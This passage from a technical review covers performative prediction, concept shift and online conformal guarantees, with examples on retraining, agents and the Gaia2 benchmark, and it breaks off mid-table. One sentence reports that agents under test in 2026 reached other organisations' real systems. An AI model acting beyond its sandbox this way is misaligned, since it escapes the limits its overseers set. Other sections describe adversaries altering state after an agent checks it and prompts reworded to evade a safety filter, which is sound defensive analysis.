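The stable model's predictions come true, while the optimal model's are exaggerated. The optimal model still has a lower loss, because its exaggerated predictions push outcomes towards the extremes, where they are easier to predict. This leaves some applicants worse off. Among those with an unfavourable record, 25% repay under the stable model and only 23.3% under the optimal one.

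*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can match the outcomes it causes and still have the highest performative risk possible. Suppose that a bank fails with exactly the probability that a famous analyst announces. Every forecast is then correct as a probability, but a forecast of 50% has an average squared error of 0.25, the worst available, while forecasts of 0% and 100% both have an error of zero. Low performative risk also doesn't show that a model is good for anyone, since the bank survives under the 0% forecast and fails under the 100% forecast, with opposite consequences for its customers.

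Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) explains that a developer can check stability by retraining on current data and seeing whether the model stays the same. To check optimality, the developer would have to know how well every other model would perform on the data its own deployment would produce. Even a careful auditor with fresh labels will find nothing wrong with a stable model, although a different model might have led to better outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers.

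### When repeated retraining settles down

Developers usually respond to shifting data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model under three conditions:

- The data respond to the model only gradually. If two models differ by a distance s, the data they bring about differ by at most εs. The measure for the data is the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
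- The slope of the loss changes by at most β for each unit of change in the data.
- The loss curves upwards, so that its slope rises by at least γ for each unit of distance from the best model.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges. The argument takes three steps:

1. Deploying a model at distance s from the old one moves the data by at most εs.
2. Moving the data by εs changes the slope of the average loss, measured at the old best model, by at most βεs.
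3. Since the slope rises by at least γ per unit of distance, the new best model lies within βεs/γ of the old one.

Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, and if that factor is below 1, the distance shrinks towards zero.

Suppose a property site estimates the price of a standard flat, in tens of thousands of pounds. Buyers and sellers use the estimate as a guide, so when the site shows θ, flats sell for 10 + 0.5θ on average. (*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) cites work reporting that Zillow's estimates affect real sale prices.) With the squared loss, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that ε is below 1, and here it is 0.5. Before the site shows any estimate (θ = 0), flats sell for 10. The site learns this and shows 10, and prices rise to 15. It retrains and shows 15,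 and prices rise to 17.5. The next estimates are 17.5 and 18.75, and the sequence tends to 20, where the estimate and the average price agree.

At every step before that, the estimate fits the site's training data but misses the prices that follow, first by 5, then by 2.5, then by 1.25. The stable estimate is also the optimal one in this case, because the site changes the average price but not how widely prices vary around it. But the estimate itself accounts for half of the price of 20, and a surveyor who valued the flat at 10 before the site existed was right at the time.

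The outcome depends on the feedback factor, the number in front of θ.

| Average price when the site shows θ | Successive estimates | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 + 0.5θ | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Tends to 20 |
| 10 − 0.5θ | 0, 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | Swings around 6.67 and settles there |
| 10 + θ | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | Rises by 10 each time, and no stable estimate exists |
| 10 + 1.5θ | 0, 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25 | Rises faster and faster |

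In the last row, a stable estimate exists in theory, at −20, but each round of retraining multiplies the distance from it by 1.5. Retraining more often would only make the estimates diverge sooner. Real prices would eventually stop rising, because no straight-line rule holds forever, but the theory does not predict at what level.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if any one of the conditions is dropped, there are cases in which retraining never settles. They also simulated a bank using data on 18,357 real borrowers, and wrote a rule for how the borrowers would change some of their features in response to the bank's model. In a version with two features, retraining settled close to the optimal model at ε = 25 and swung back and forth at ε = 100. In the main simulation, the condition held only at the smallest value they tried, 0.01, so retraining can settle well outside the range that the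 theorem covers. However, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues report later work by Kabra and Patel in which retraining settled far from the optimal model, or did not settle at all, under simple and realistic kinds of feedback.

### Predictions that change P(Y|X)

A model can change the mix of cases, the relation between input and outcome, or both. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) illustrates the difference with hospitals. A system that sorts patients by urgency may cause covariate shift by changing which patients turn up, while the link between symptoms and illness stays the same. A system that predicts readmissions can cause concept shift by leading staff to give high-risk patients extra care. The care prevents readmissions, so the same patient record now goes with a different outcome. A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts, as when doctors withdraw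 treatment from a patient because a model predicts death, and the patient's death then confirms the prediction.

Retraining can do harm when a system's actions change the outcomes it is judged on. Suppose that 40% of patients with a certain record return to hospital without extra care and 20% return with it, and that the hospital gives extra care whenever the predicted risk is above 30%. The first model predicts 40%, so the patients get the care and 20% return. The developer concludes that the model overestimates the risk and retrains it. The new model predicts 20%, so the hospital stops the extra care and 40% return.

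Lending has the same structure. Suppose that applicants with a certain record default 10% of the time on a cheap loan and 20% of the time on an expensive one. The bank's old model rated them risky and the bank charged them a high rate, so its data show 20% defaults. A new model rates them safe, the bank charges less, and 10% default. P(Y|X) has halved, although the applicants are the same people with the same records. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues write the relation as follows, with Ŷ for the prediction:

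```
P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X,Ŷ) P(Ŷ|X)        (sum over the predictions Ŷ)
```

The formula for the two drug guidelines also applies here, with the model's own output as the hidden context. The relation between record, rating and default stays fixed, but replacing the model changes how often each rating occurs. If the effect of the prediction is linear with slope α, the expected squared error of a model fitted to data from before the replacement rises by α²d² afterward, where d² is the average squared difference between the old and new models' predictions. For a slope of 0.5 and predictions that differ by 0.2, the increase is 0.01.

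To predict the effect of a new model, the bank needs to know P(Y|X,Ŷ) for ratings it may not have given. It cannot learn this from past data if it did not record its predictions, and often cannot even if it did. A model normally gives the same rating to the same record every time, so every applicant in the example got an expensive loan, and the bank has no data on what they would have done with a cheap one. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that past data alone cannot, in general, identify the effect when the old model is deterministic. They also describe three situations in which past data can identify it.

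The most dependable approach relies on randomness in the old model's predictions. If each record had some chance of getting any rating the new model might give, the bank can compare outcomes directly. The drawback is that some applicants get a worse rate by chance, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation bars lenders from running such experiments.

The bank can also use the cutoff between safe and risky ratings to measure the effect of the rating. Suppose defaults rise smoothly with the applicant's debt, except for a jump from 12% to 17% at the level where the rating changes from safe to risky. Applicants just above and below that level are nearly identical, so the five-point jump is the effect of the rating. To estimate the effect on applicants far from the cutoff, the bank has to assume the rating adds the same amount to everyone's risk.

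In the remaining case, the old model is more complicated than the relation it tried to capture. Suppose the bank knows that, apart from the effect of the prediction, defaults depend linearly on debt x, and its old model predicted 0.3x + 0.1x². If the recorded defaults contain a curved part of 0.05x², it can only have come from the prediction, so each unit of prediction adds 0.5 units to the outcome. This estimate depends entirely on the assumption of linearity, which the bank cannot verify with the same data.

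Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested their results on US census data to which they added artificial effects of prediction. When one of these three situations held, a model that received the old predictions as an extra input still worked well under the new predictor. When none held, the extra input made the model worse. Their analysis doesn't cover cases in which one person's outcome depends on the predictions given to others, as in traffic, or cases in which people change their inputs to get a better verdict, as the book-buying parents did.

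Language models have an advantage here because developers usually set them to pick among possible responses at random. A log of requests, responses and results could show how different responses to the same request turned out. But when an assistant recommends a lender or a treatment, the log rarely includes the result.

### Changing what people want

For many requests the acceptable response depends on what the user likes, and a system can change that. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a service which wants a low loss after deployment has two ways to get it. One is learning, which means fitting the preferences people already have. The other is steering, which means moving people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. They separate the two by splitting the loss of a new model θ, where φ is the model now in use:

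```
loss of θ on D(θ)  =  loss of θ on D(φ)  +  [ loss of θ on D(θ) − loss of θ on D(φ) ]
                      (learning)            (steering)
```

Suppose a music service can play only one genre, and 60% of its listeners prefer jazz while 40% prefer rock. If it plays jazz, it disappoints 40% of them, now and later. If it plays rock, it disappoints 60% at first, but after six months enough listeners have come to like rock that it disappoints only 25%. Rock's loss after deployment is therefore 0.25, which is the 0.60 loss under the original tastes minus 0.35 from the change in tastes. A service that chose by satisfaction after six months would play rock, although most of its listeners preferred jazz when they arrived.

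If a music service steers a listener toward rock, the label "likes rock" may be correct after six months, but that doesn't show whether the service did well by the listener. Older labels don't settle this either, since people are allowed to change their tastes, and discovering rock may have been good for them. To measure how much of the satisfaction comes from steering, a developer needs a record of preferences from before deployment and a group of similar people who did not use the service. Without that group, the developer can't tell whether a rise in satisfaction came from the system adapting to its users or from the users adapting to the system.

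The argument is theoretical and the music numbers are invented, so they are not evidence of how strongly today's assistants change their users' preferences. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say the power to steer depends on market position. A service with few users can do little except learn, while a dominant platform can also steer.

A company can also steer people by showing them one model and making decisions with another, a practice studied by Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues. In one of their examples, an airline displays one price on comparison sites and charges a different one on its own site. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people want a ticket at £100 and that each extra £2 puts off one of them. An airline that charges what it displays earns the most at £150, with 75 buyers and £11,250 in revenue. If it displays £100 and charges £150, and everyone still buys, it takes £15,000. Sanguino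 Bautiste and colleagues prove that separating the two models can lower the institution's risk below what any honest deployment can reach. They also find that an institution's concern for its reputation is not enough to protect users.

### When actions change only the mix of cases

An agent that makes bookings, buys things or edits files changes its world more directly than a forecast does. This does not necessarily cause concept shift. Researchers often model an agent's task as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. If the agent observes the full state, and the rules and the goal stay fixed, the best action in each state also stays fixed. The agent's earlier actions affect only which states it reaches. A chess program that plays a new opening reaches positions its developers never tested, but the best move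 in any position does not change.

Such a change is covariate shift, which importance weights can correct for in principle, but in practice the weights become very large. To weight a recorded run, we divide the new agent's probability of taking the recorded action by the old agent's at each step, then multiply these ratios together. If the new agent is twice as likely to take the recorded action at each of 20 steps, the weight is 2²⁰, or more than a million, so a single run can outweigh all the others in the test.

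An agent's own actions can cause concept shift when the agent observes only part of the state. Suppose an agent manages a shop's supplies, checks the stock once an hour, and orders more when the screen shows "low stock". Deliveries take 48 hours, and the screen does not show pending orders. In a test where every case starts with no pending orders, "order more" is always the right response to that screen. In use, it is right at the first check and wrong at the next 47, because the agent has already ordered. The probability that "order more" is correct for the same input falls from 100% in the test to about 2% in use. A single-step test cannot reveal this change because it does not include the effects of the agent's earlier orders.

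The theory of performative prediction covers this case poorly. Its basic version, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, assumes that the environment has no memory and responds to each model as though it were the first one deployed, but an order on its way is a form of memory. The developer can restore a fixed relation between input and correct response by adding open orders to the screen or keeping the agent's past actions in its prompt, as long as that record is complete and includes other agents' orders.

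In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached other organisations' real systems, although test environments are supposed to keep an agent's actions away from the real world.

### A world that moves while the agent thinks

The state can also change independently of the agent. Most older tests could not measure how agents handle this, because nothing in them changed unless the agent acted. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, such as email, a calendar and a taxi service, and 101 tools for operating them. Time keeps passing during a task, and the simulation platform, described in *ARE* (2025), introduces events without waiting for the agent. People wrote 800 scenarios, and the researchers made another 320 by modifying some of them.

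In one scenario, the user plans to view a property with a friend and asks the agent to update the calendar if she suggests another time or place. Her reply changes which calendar entry is correct. In another, the agent must ask colleagues who is ordering the cab, and order it itself if nobody answers within three minutes. A program compares every change the agent makes with the changes the scenario requires. On 450 runs that people also graded, the program's grades matched theirs 98% of the time.

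The table shows some of the results as percentages of scenarios completed. "Minimal", "low" and "high" are settings for how much GPT-5 reasons before it acts.

| Model | Carrying out instructions | Searching | Adapting to events | Acting on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 31.9 | 26.2 | 19.2 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 52.7 | 64.2 | 30.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 69.2 | 79.6 | 40.4 | 0.0 |
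| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 59.8 | 38.1 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 57.7 | 17.5 | 7.3 |

With more reasoning, GPT-5 did better at following instructions, searching and adapting, but its score on timing fell to zero. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock while the models were thinking, GPT-5 (high) rose from 0.0% to 34.4% on the timed scenarios, and Claude 4 Sonnet from 8.1% to 26.7%. So in about a third of these scenarios, GPT-5 could work out the right actions, but they were no longer right by the time it took them.

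The gap between searching and adapting is weaker evidence because the two groups contain different tasks, and the adaptive ones may be harder for other reasons. All the models date from 2025 or earlier and were well behind the strongest by October 2026. The researchers' software also let an agent do only one thing at a time, which makes some of the timed scenarios nearly impossible. The changes in Gaia2 come mostly from scripted events and simulated people, so it measures how well agents cope with a changing world and provides less evidence about the changes that agents cause themselves over weeks of use.

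### The gap between check and use

Even a quick agent acts on a state that it observed a moment earlier. In computer security, this weakness is called "time of check to time of use": a program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts as though it still held. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) applies the idea to agents based on language models. For example, an agent sees that a colleague is free at 3 p.m. and books the slot, but somebody else has taken it in between.

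Lilienthal and Hong took 66 tasks from an existing test of agents in banking, travel, messaging and office work, each of which needs at least two actions. By their own reading, 56 of the 66 were open to this problem, because a later action relied on something that an earlier one had looked up. They tried three defences, mainly with GPT-4o:

- They had a model rewrite the user's request so as to discourage plans that check first and act later. This lowered the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
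- They had a monitor look for risky pairs of tools. It detected 14% of the vulnerable sequences that the agent produced.
- They fused risky pairs into a single tool, so that the check and the action ran together. In the messaging tasks this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the average gap fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. The shorter gap is the firmer result, because the drop from 12% to 8% is about three runs out of 66 and could be chance. The 12% also seems too low, given 55 vulnerable plans. It probably counts only the runs that the monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 is about eight runs, or 12% of 66. If so, both percentages leave out most of the vulnerable runs.

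A gap between looking and acting matters more when the world changes faster. Suppose a shared calendar changes at random once every ten minutes on average. The probability that it changes within 1.77 seconds is about 0.3%, and fusing the tools lowers this to about 0.01%. If the agent instead reasons for five minutes before acting, the probability is 39%. Most of the risk from ordinary changes therefore comes from long deliberation, as in Gaia2's timed scenarios.

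An adversary can deliberately change the state right after the check. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, found only two studies of this weakness in agents. One of them found it in ten open-source browser agents and on many real websites, where a page can change after the agent has planned its next click.

Combining the check and the action into a single step works when the condition is simple enough to write down in advance, such as "book 3 p.m. if it is still free". It helps less when the decision needs judgment, because the agent cannot read the result of the check before the action goes ahead. To decide whether an invoice looks genuine, for example, an agent must first read it, and the bank details may change while it reads. Checking again just before paying leaves less time for a change but does not rule one out, and checking afterwards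 does not help if the payment is irreversible.

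## Which guarantees survive when the correct answer is allowed to move?

A guarantee can survive concept shift if the correct responses change only slowly or slightly, or if the developer keeps learning the correct responses while people use the system. Several methods rely on these conditions, and most need a steady supply of fresh labels.

### Learning only from recent examples

Suppose that the correct responses drift gradually, and a developer trains a classifier on the latest n labelled examples. If n is small, chance variation makes the classifier inaccurate. If n is large, many of the examples are out of date. Apart from constant factors, the two problems add up to

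```
error above the best achievable  ≤  sqrt(d/n) + nΔ
```

Here d measures the complexity of the chosen class of classifiers, and Δ is the total variation distance between the distributions of consecutive examples. "The best achievable" is the lowest current error rate of any classifier in that class. Since Δ covers inputs and correct responses together, the developer doesn't need to know which is drifting.

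A linear rule on three features has d = 4. If Δ is one in a million, the bound depends on n as follows.

| Latest examples used | Chance variation, sqrt(d/n) | Drift, nΔ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 0.1% | 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 10.0% | 10.6% |

The best n is proportional to (d/Δ²)^(1/3), which makes the bound proportional to (dΔ)^(1/3). Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, credit this rate to a 1998 paper by Long and note that it is tight, so no algorithm can in general improve on it by more than a constant factor. Because of the cube root, halving the error requires drift eight times slower. Helmbold and Long's earlier condition requires drift only a little more than four times slower, but it assumes that some available classifier is always exactly right.

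The bound is useless for retraining a whole language model. If d is a million and Δ is one in a million, then dΔ = 1 and the bound exceeds 100%. It is more useful for small choices, such as picking the best of 16 ready-made prompts, where d is at most 4 because it cannot exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of options.

Choosing n by this formula requires knowing Δ, which developers rarely do. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm chooses n without it:

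1. Start with the latest example, so that the window size r is 1.
2. Compute every available classifier's error rate on the latest r examples and on the latest 2r, and find the largest difference between the two.
3. If chance could explain that difference, double r and repeat.
4. If chance could not explain it, stop and train on the latest r examples.

This works because doubling the window reduces chance variation by a known amount, and the difference in step 2 limits how much drift the older half can add. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that, with high probability, the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best window's error. The proof multiplies the chance term by 21, so the real guarantee is much weaker than the table suggests. For the simpler task of estimating how often each of many categories occurs, *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024)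 describes a method that can give a tighter bound by using the data to estimate the chance error.

The theorem also covers sudden changes, because it depends on the largest distance between today's distribution and any other in the window. If a new policy reverses the correct label on 8% of messages, keeping the old examples adds at most 8 points of error. Dropping them leaves an error of about sqrt(4/n), where n counts only the examples since the change. That error falls below 8 points after 625 new labels, so the old examples are worth keeping until then.

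### Calibrating on recent cases

Conformal prediction can favour recent data in a similar way. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives each calibration case a weight, which the developer fixes before seeing the data and usually makes smaller for older cases. The threshold is a quantile of the weighted scores, with some weight placed at infinity, as in the method of Tibshirani and colleagues. That method uses importance weights to correct for a known change in the mix of inputs, whereas weights based on age limit the loss of coverage from an unknown change of any kind.

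Let R be the list of scores with the new case's score at the end, and Rᵢ the same list after case i and the new case have traded places. Then

```
coverage  ≥  1 − α − Σ vᵢ TV(R, Rᵢ),     where vᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1)
```

If the cases are independent, TV(R, Rᵢ) is at most twice the total variation distance between the distribution of case i and that of the new case. If the distribution hasn't changed, every distance is zero and the weights don't reduce the guaranteed coverage. The guarantee depends only on the scores, so many questions on a new topic don't weaken it if the model's scores for the correct responses are distributed as before.

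Suppose that the distance to the new case grows by 1 in 10,000 for each step back in time, and that each case counts a fixed fraction of the one after it. For a target of 90%, and with a long record of past cases:

| Weight relative to the next case | Possible loss of coverage | Weight placed at infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 points | just over 10% |
| 0.99 | 2 points | 1% |
| 0.999 | 20 points | 0.1% |

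With a decay factor of 0.99, coverage is at least 88%, and the threshold is about as stable as one from 200 unweighted cases. A factor of 0.999 gives old cases too much weight. A factor of 0.9 reduces their weight so quickly that more than 10% of the total weight is at infinity, so the 90% threshold is infinite and every set contains every possible response.

After a sudden change, the guarantee recovers as new labels come in. If a policy reverses 8% of labels and the factor is 0.99, the possible loss falls from about 16 points to about 2 after 200 more labelled cases.

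The developer can't calculate the loss of coverage in a real deployment, because the distances are unknown. Barber and colleagues argue that a rough idea of the change, such as knowing that it is gradual, is enough to choose sensible weights. They also point out that nobody can say in advance whether coverage will be too low or too high, because it falls if outcomes become harder to predict and rises if they become easier. In their experiment on Australian electricity use, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it.

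### Adjusting after every mistake

The method of Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, needs no limit on the change at all. It keeps a number αₜ, called the level, and builds the next prediction set as though αₜ were the error rate to aim for. A lower level means a larger set. Once the correct response is known, the method adjusts the level:

```
next level  =  αₜ + γ (α − errₜ)
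```

Here α is the true target error rate, errₜ is 1 if the set missed the correct response and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.009 and each hit raises it by 0.001. These changes balance when one set in ten misses.

The long-run guarantee follows in three steps:

1. If the level falls below 0, the set contains every response and cannot miss, so the level rises again. If it goes above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the level falls. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
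2. After T cases, the level equals the starting level α₁ plus γ times the sum of all the terms (α − errₜ).
3. Since the level stays within limits, so does that sum. Dividing by Tγ gives

```
| average error − α |  ≤  ( max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ ) / (Tγ)
```

With a step size of 0.01, 10,000 cases and a starting level of 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.91/100 = 0.0091, so the average error is between 9.09% and 10.91%, whatever happens to the inputs and the correct responses. In the dangerous direction, where the error is too high, the same argument gives a tighter limit of (α₁ + γ)/(Tγ), so the average can exceed 10% by at most 0.11 percentage points.

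The guarantee is weak until many cases have passed. After 100 cases the bound is 0.91, which rules out almost nothing, and after 1,000 it is 0.091. A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the sets swing between too small and too large. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 to predict the volatility of 12 stocks. They show four stocks on which a fixed level clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, and report that the adaptive method did well on all 12.

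### On target with useless answers

A program can ignore its input and still have an error rate of exactly 10%, by returning every possible response nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time. The long-run bound does not rule out this kind of behaviour, and adaptive conformal inference can end up behaving this way.

Suppose a filter was calibrated only on cases from before a policy change that reversed every label. The filter was so confident in the old labels that the newly correct label now scores worse than any calibration case. The level starts at 0.1, and the first 12 prediction sets miss the correct label, which lowers the level to −0.008. The next eight sets contain both labels, and the level returns to 0. At that level the threshold is the highest calibration score, so the next set misses, the following nine contain both labels, and the pattern repeats. After 10,000 cases,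 1,010 sets have missed, an error rate of 10.1%, which is within the bound. But every set either omitted the correct label or contained both labels, so none could have helped a moderator.

Gibbs and Candès advise recomputing the scores regularly from recent data, which would end this pattern once enough new labels had come in. A milder version can persist. If the policy reverses the correct answer for only 8% of messages, the sets could miss all of those and 2.2% of the rest, and the average miss rate would still be 10%. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes coverage averaged over a stream as a weaker guarantee than coverage of the next case. An average also offers little reassurance where a single miss causes irreversible harm.

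### When the correct response arrives late

So far each correct response has arrived before the next case, but an appeal against a moderation decision may take weeks. Suppose the filter from the previous example learns each correct label 500 cases late. It issues about 510 wrong sets before enough correct labels arrive to push the level below 0. The correct labels for the remaining wrong sets then lower the level to about −4.5. Each hit raises the level by only 0.001, so the filter has to issue about 4,500 sets containing both labels before the level returns to 0.

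With a delay of D cases, up to about D misses may have happened but not yet been reported when the level reaches 0. The number of misses above target can therefore reach about α₁/γ + D(1 − α). For D = 500 that is 460, which puts the miss rate over 10,000 cases 4.6 percentage points above target, compared with 0.1 without the delay. The level can also rise above 1. For a related method with delays of up to D rounds, *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves that the level can rise no higher than 1 + Dγα.

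*Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes a different, earlier approach that splits the stream into D interleaved streams and runs the method separately on each. Each run then receives its feedback before its next case, but it sees only T/D cases, so the bound is D times as large. With 10 runs, 0.0091 becomes 0.091, and with 500 it exceeds 1. The paper also notes that a system may be able to track only a limited number of pending cases, a practical problem that existing methods for late feedback ignore.

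Late labels also weaken the other methods. For a classifier trained on its n most recent labeled examples, a label delay of m cases raises the drift term in the error bound from nΔ to (n + m)Δ. With a Δ of one in a million, a delay of 50,000 cases adds 5 percentage points to the bound.

The harm from delayed feedback depends on how quickly the correct answer changes. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) frames the question as whether the information in late feedback "remains useful". A month's delay does little harm if a policy changes once a year. If the policy changes every few weeks, the feedback may describe a rule no longer in force and lead the method to adjust in the wrong direction.

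### Thumbs up, thumbs down

Chatbot users seldom supply the correct response. At best, they click thumbs up or thumbs down on the one they received. Theorists call this bandit feedback, meaning that the system gets feedback only on the response it gave. According to *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), earlier conformal methods for partial feedback assumed that cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. This assumption rules out drift.

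Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, dropped that assumption and tested their method on language models. Their system gives the model's answer if the model's confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise replies "I don't know". They measure confidence by how well five sampled responses agree. For each question, the system randomly draws one of 1,000 thresholds, favouring those that have worked well. It controls the error rate among the answers it gives.

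Each thumbs up or thumbs down rates only one threshold's decision, which would make learning slow. Lee and colleagues speed it up by using the fact that every threshold below the model's confidence would have produced the same answer, so one thumbs down counts against all of them. If the system says "I don't know", it learns only that every threshold above the model's confidence would have done the same.

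They prove that the number of wrong answers above target, per question, shrinks in proportion to sqrt(ln H / T), where H is the number of thresholds and T the number of questions. With 1,000 thresholds and 60,000 questions, the bound is 5.3 extra wrong answers per 100 questions, with 95% confidence. The result holds even if an adversary chooses each question and its correct answer after seeing the system's behavior on earlier ones.

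In one test they mixed two sets of trivia-style questions, one of them harder, and set a target error rate of 10%. These were the error rates after 60,000 questions:

| Share of harder questions | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 8.7% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 9.3% | 10.8% | 13.0% |

The overshoot is within what the formula allows. The average also combines error rates of roughly 16% to 21% on the harder set of questions with 5% to 7% on the easier set. In a simulated conversation where another model asked the questions, the error rate fell to about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with about 19% for a system that always answered.

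These tests all changed the questions but not the correct answers, so the only evidence on concept shift is the proof, which allows the correct answers to change. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback came from a small language model that could see the reference answers and agreed with human judges on 92% of a sample of responses. Real users don't have reference answers, and someone who believes that PayPal's former chief executive is still in charge will give an outdated answer a thumbs up. The guarantee will then hold for the feedback but not for factual accuracy. The system can also meet its target by saying "I don't know" to almost everything, much as a conformal method can meet its target by returning every possible response.

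### No feedback on any answer

Some safety systems get no feedback on the cases they decide. For example, a lightweight filter may handle most prompts alone and pass a few to a human reviewer, so only the reviewed prompts have reliable labels. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies this setting. In each round, its method either issues a prediction set or asks for the correct label, and it gets no feedback on whether the sets it issues are right.

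It asks at random, which matters because a random sample shows how every threshold would have done, including on the kinds of case that the filter is sure about. With M possible thresholds and T cases, the method asks for a label on an expected share of 1/T^(1/3) of the cases, and

```
expected coverage  ≥  β − ( 2 sqrt(ln M) + 1 ) / T^(1/3)
```

The developer chooses the target coverage, β. Each request for a label counts as a miss, so the guarantee already accounts for these requests. With 32 thresholds and a million cases, the method needs about 10,000 labels, and coverage falls at most 4.7 points below β. With 6,404 cases, the shortfall can reach 25 points.

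That second figure is the size of one of Skalse and colleagues' tests. They trained a small classifier only on ordinary prompts to label each one "safe" or as one of 13 kinds of risk, then tested it on prompts that an adversary might have reworded. It was 79% accurate on ordinary prompts and 59% accurate on the reworded ones. With β at 0.75 and 64 thresholds, the prediction sets for the reworded prompts included the correct class 72% of the time and contained an average of three of the 14 classes. Adaptive conformal inference, which was given every label, needed smaller sets for the same coverage, but Skalse and colleagues call the gap "surprisingly small" because their method received only about 5% of the labels.

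Here too, each prompt kept its correct label, because the rewording was meant to preserve the risk. The guarantee allows labels to change, but only in a sequence that doesn't react to the method's decisions. This condition fails if a group drops its code word once the filter starts to block it, or if the system's own output changes what happens next. There is also no general limit on the size of the sets. If the correct class is always the one the classifier ranks as least likely, even the best possible sets contain every class.

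### Allowing in advance for a limited change

A developer with no fresh labels can still build prediction sets that allow for a change in P(Y|X), provided the change is small. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, treat changes in the inputs separately from changes in the correct responses, because only changes in the inputs can be detected without labels. They correct for input changes with importance weights, as Tibshirani and colleagues do. They then assume that P(Y|X) has moved by no more than a distance ρ at any input, and raise the calibration level enough to cover the worst change of that size.

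The general formula works for many measures of distance. For total variation distance it reduces to

```
calibrate at  1 − α + ρ   instead of   1 − α
```

If the target is 90% and ρ is 4%, the method calibrates at 94%. With 99 equally weighted calibration cases, the threshold is then the 94th smallest score instead of the 90th. If ρ reaches 10%, the threshold would have to be the 100th smallest of 99 scores, so the prediction set contains every possible answer. The method is therefore useful only if ρ is smaller than the error rate the developer will accept.

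Handling the two kinds of change separately requires a much smaller allowance. An earlier method by Cauchois and co-authors guards against any change in the joint distribution of X and Y up to a given distance. If the mix of inputs has moved by 0.3 and the correct responses by 0.04, the joint allowance must be at least 0.3, and at a 90% target every prediction set then includes every possible answer. If weights correct for the change in inputs, an allowance of 0.04 is enough. Errors in estimated weights lower the coverage further. Ai and Ren also offer a version that is less sensitive to these errors, and they report better robustness and efficiency than existing methods in simulations and on three real datasets.

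Requiring that P(Y|X) move by at most ρ at every input suits small changes in opinion but not a fact that changes outright, because TV(x) is then 1 at the affected questions. For total variation distance, it is enough to limit the average of TV(x) over live inputs, since that average also limits the loss of coverage. A developer who is confident that at most 4% of live traffic has new answers can calibrate at 94% and still have 90% coverage overall, though perhaps none on the affected questions. Averaging does not help with other measures of distance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, for example, is infinite as soon as a response that was never correct becomes correct.

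The weak point is ρ, because the developer has to assume its value. Past experience can help the developer choose it, for instance if reviewers rejudged a sample of old cases every quarter and changed at most 2% of the labels each time. The guarantee for the next quarter would then depend on the labels changing no more than they did in earlier quarters.

### How far a few fresh labels go

A developer with some labelled cases from live use can calibrate on them directly instead of guessing ρ. Li and colleagues do this in their audit of lung cancer triage. They assume only that the new patients in the calibration group resemble those in the evaluation group, not that P(X|Y) is the same for new patients as for old ones. They need labels to correct the model's scores for the new share of patients who have the event, to set the threshold, and to check the result. Using one patient's outcome for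 two of these steps would make the system look better than it is, so they split the patients into three separate groups.

Calibrating for a rare outcome takes many such labels. To guarantee 90% coverage for patients who have the event, conformal prediction needs at least nine of them in the calibration group. For 95% it needs 19, and for 99% it needs 99. With fewer, the threshold is infinite, so every prediction set includes the event and the system can't clear any patient without review. About 23% of patients in the group that Li and colleagues studied had the event, so finding nine takes about 40 labeled patients for calibration alone. With a separate threshold for patients who have the event, the system wrongly cleared fewer patients, but only because it sent nearly everyone to a doctor. The outcome was the patient's condition after two years, so nobody can calibrate on today's patients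 for another two years.

The table compares the methods.

| Method | Assumption in place of a fixed P(Y\|X) | Feedback needed | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
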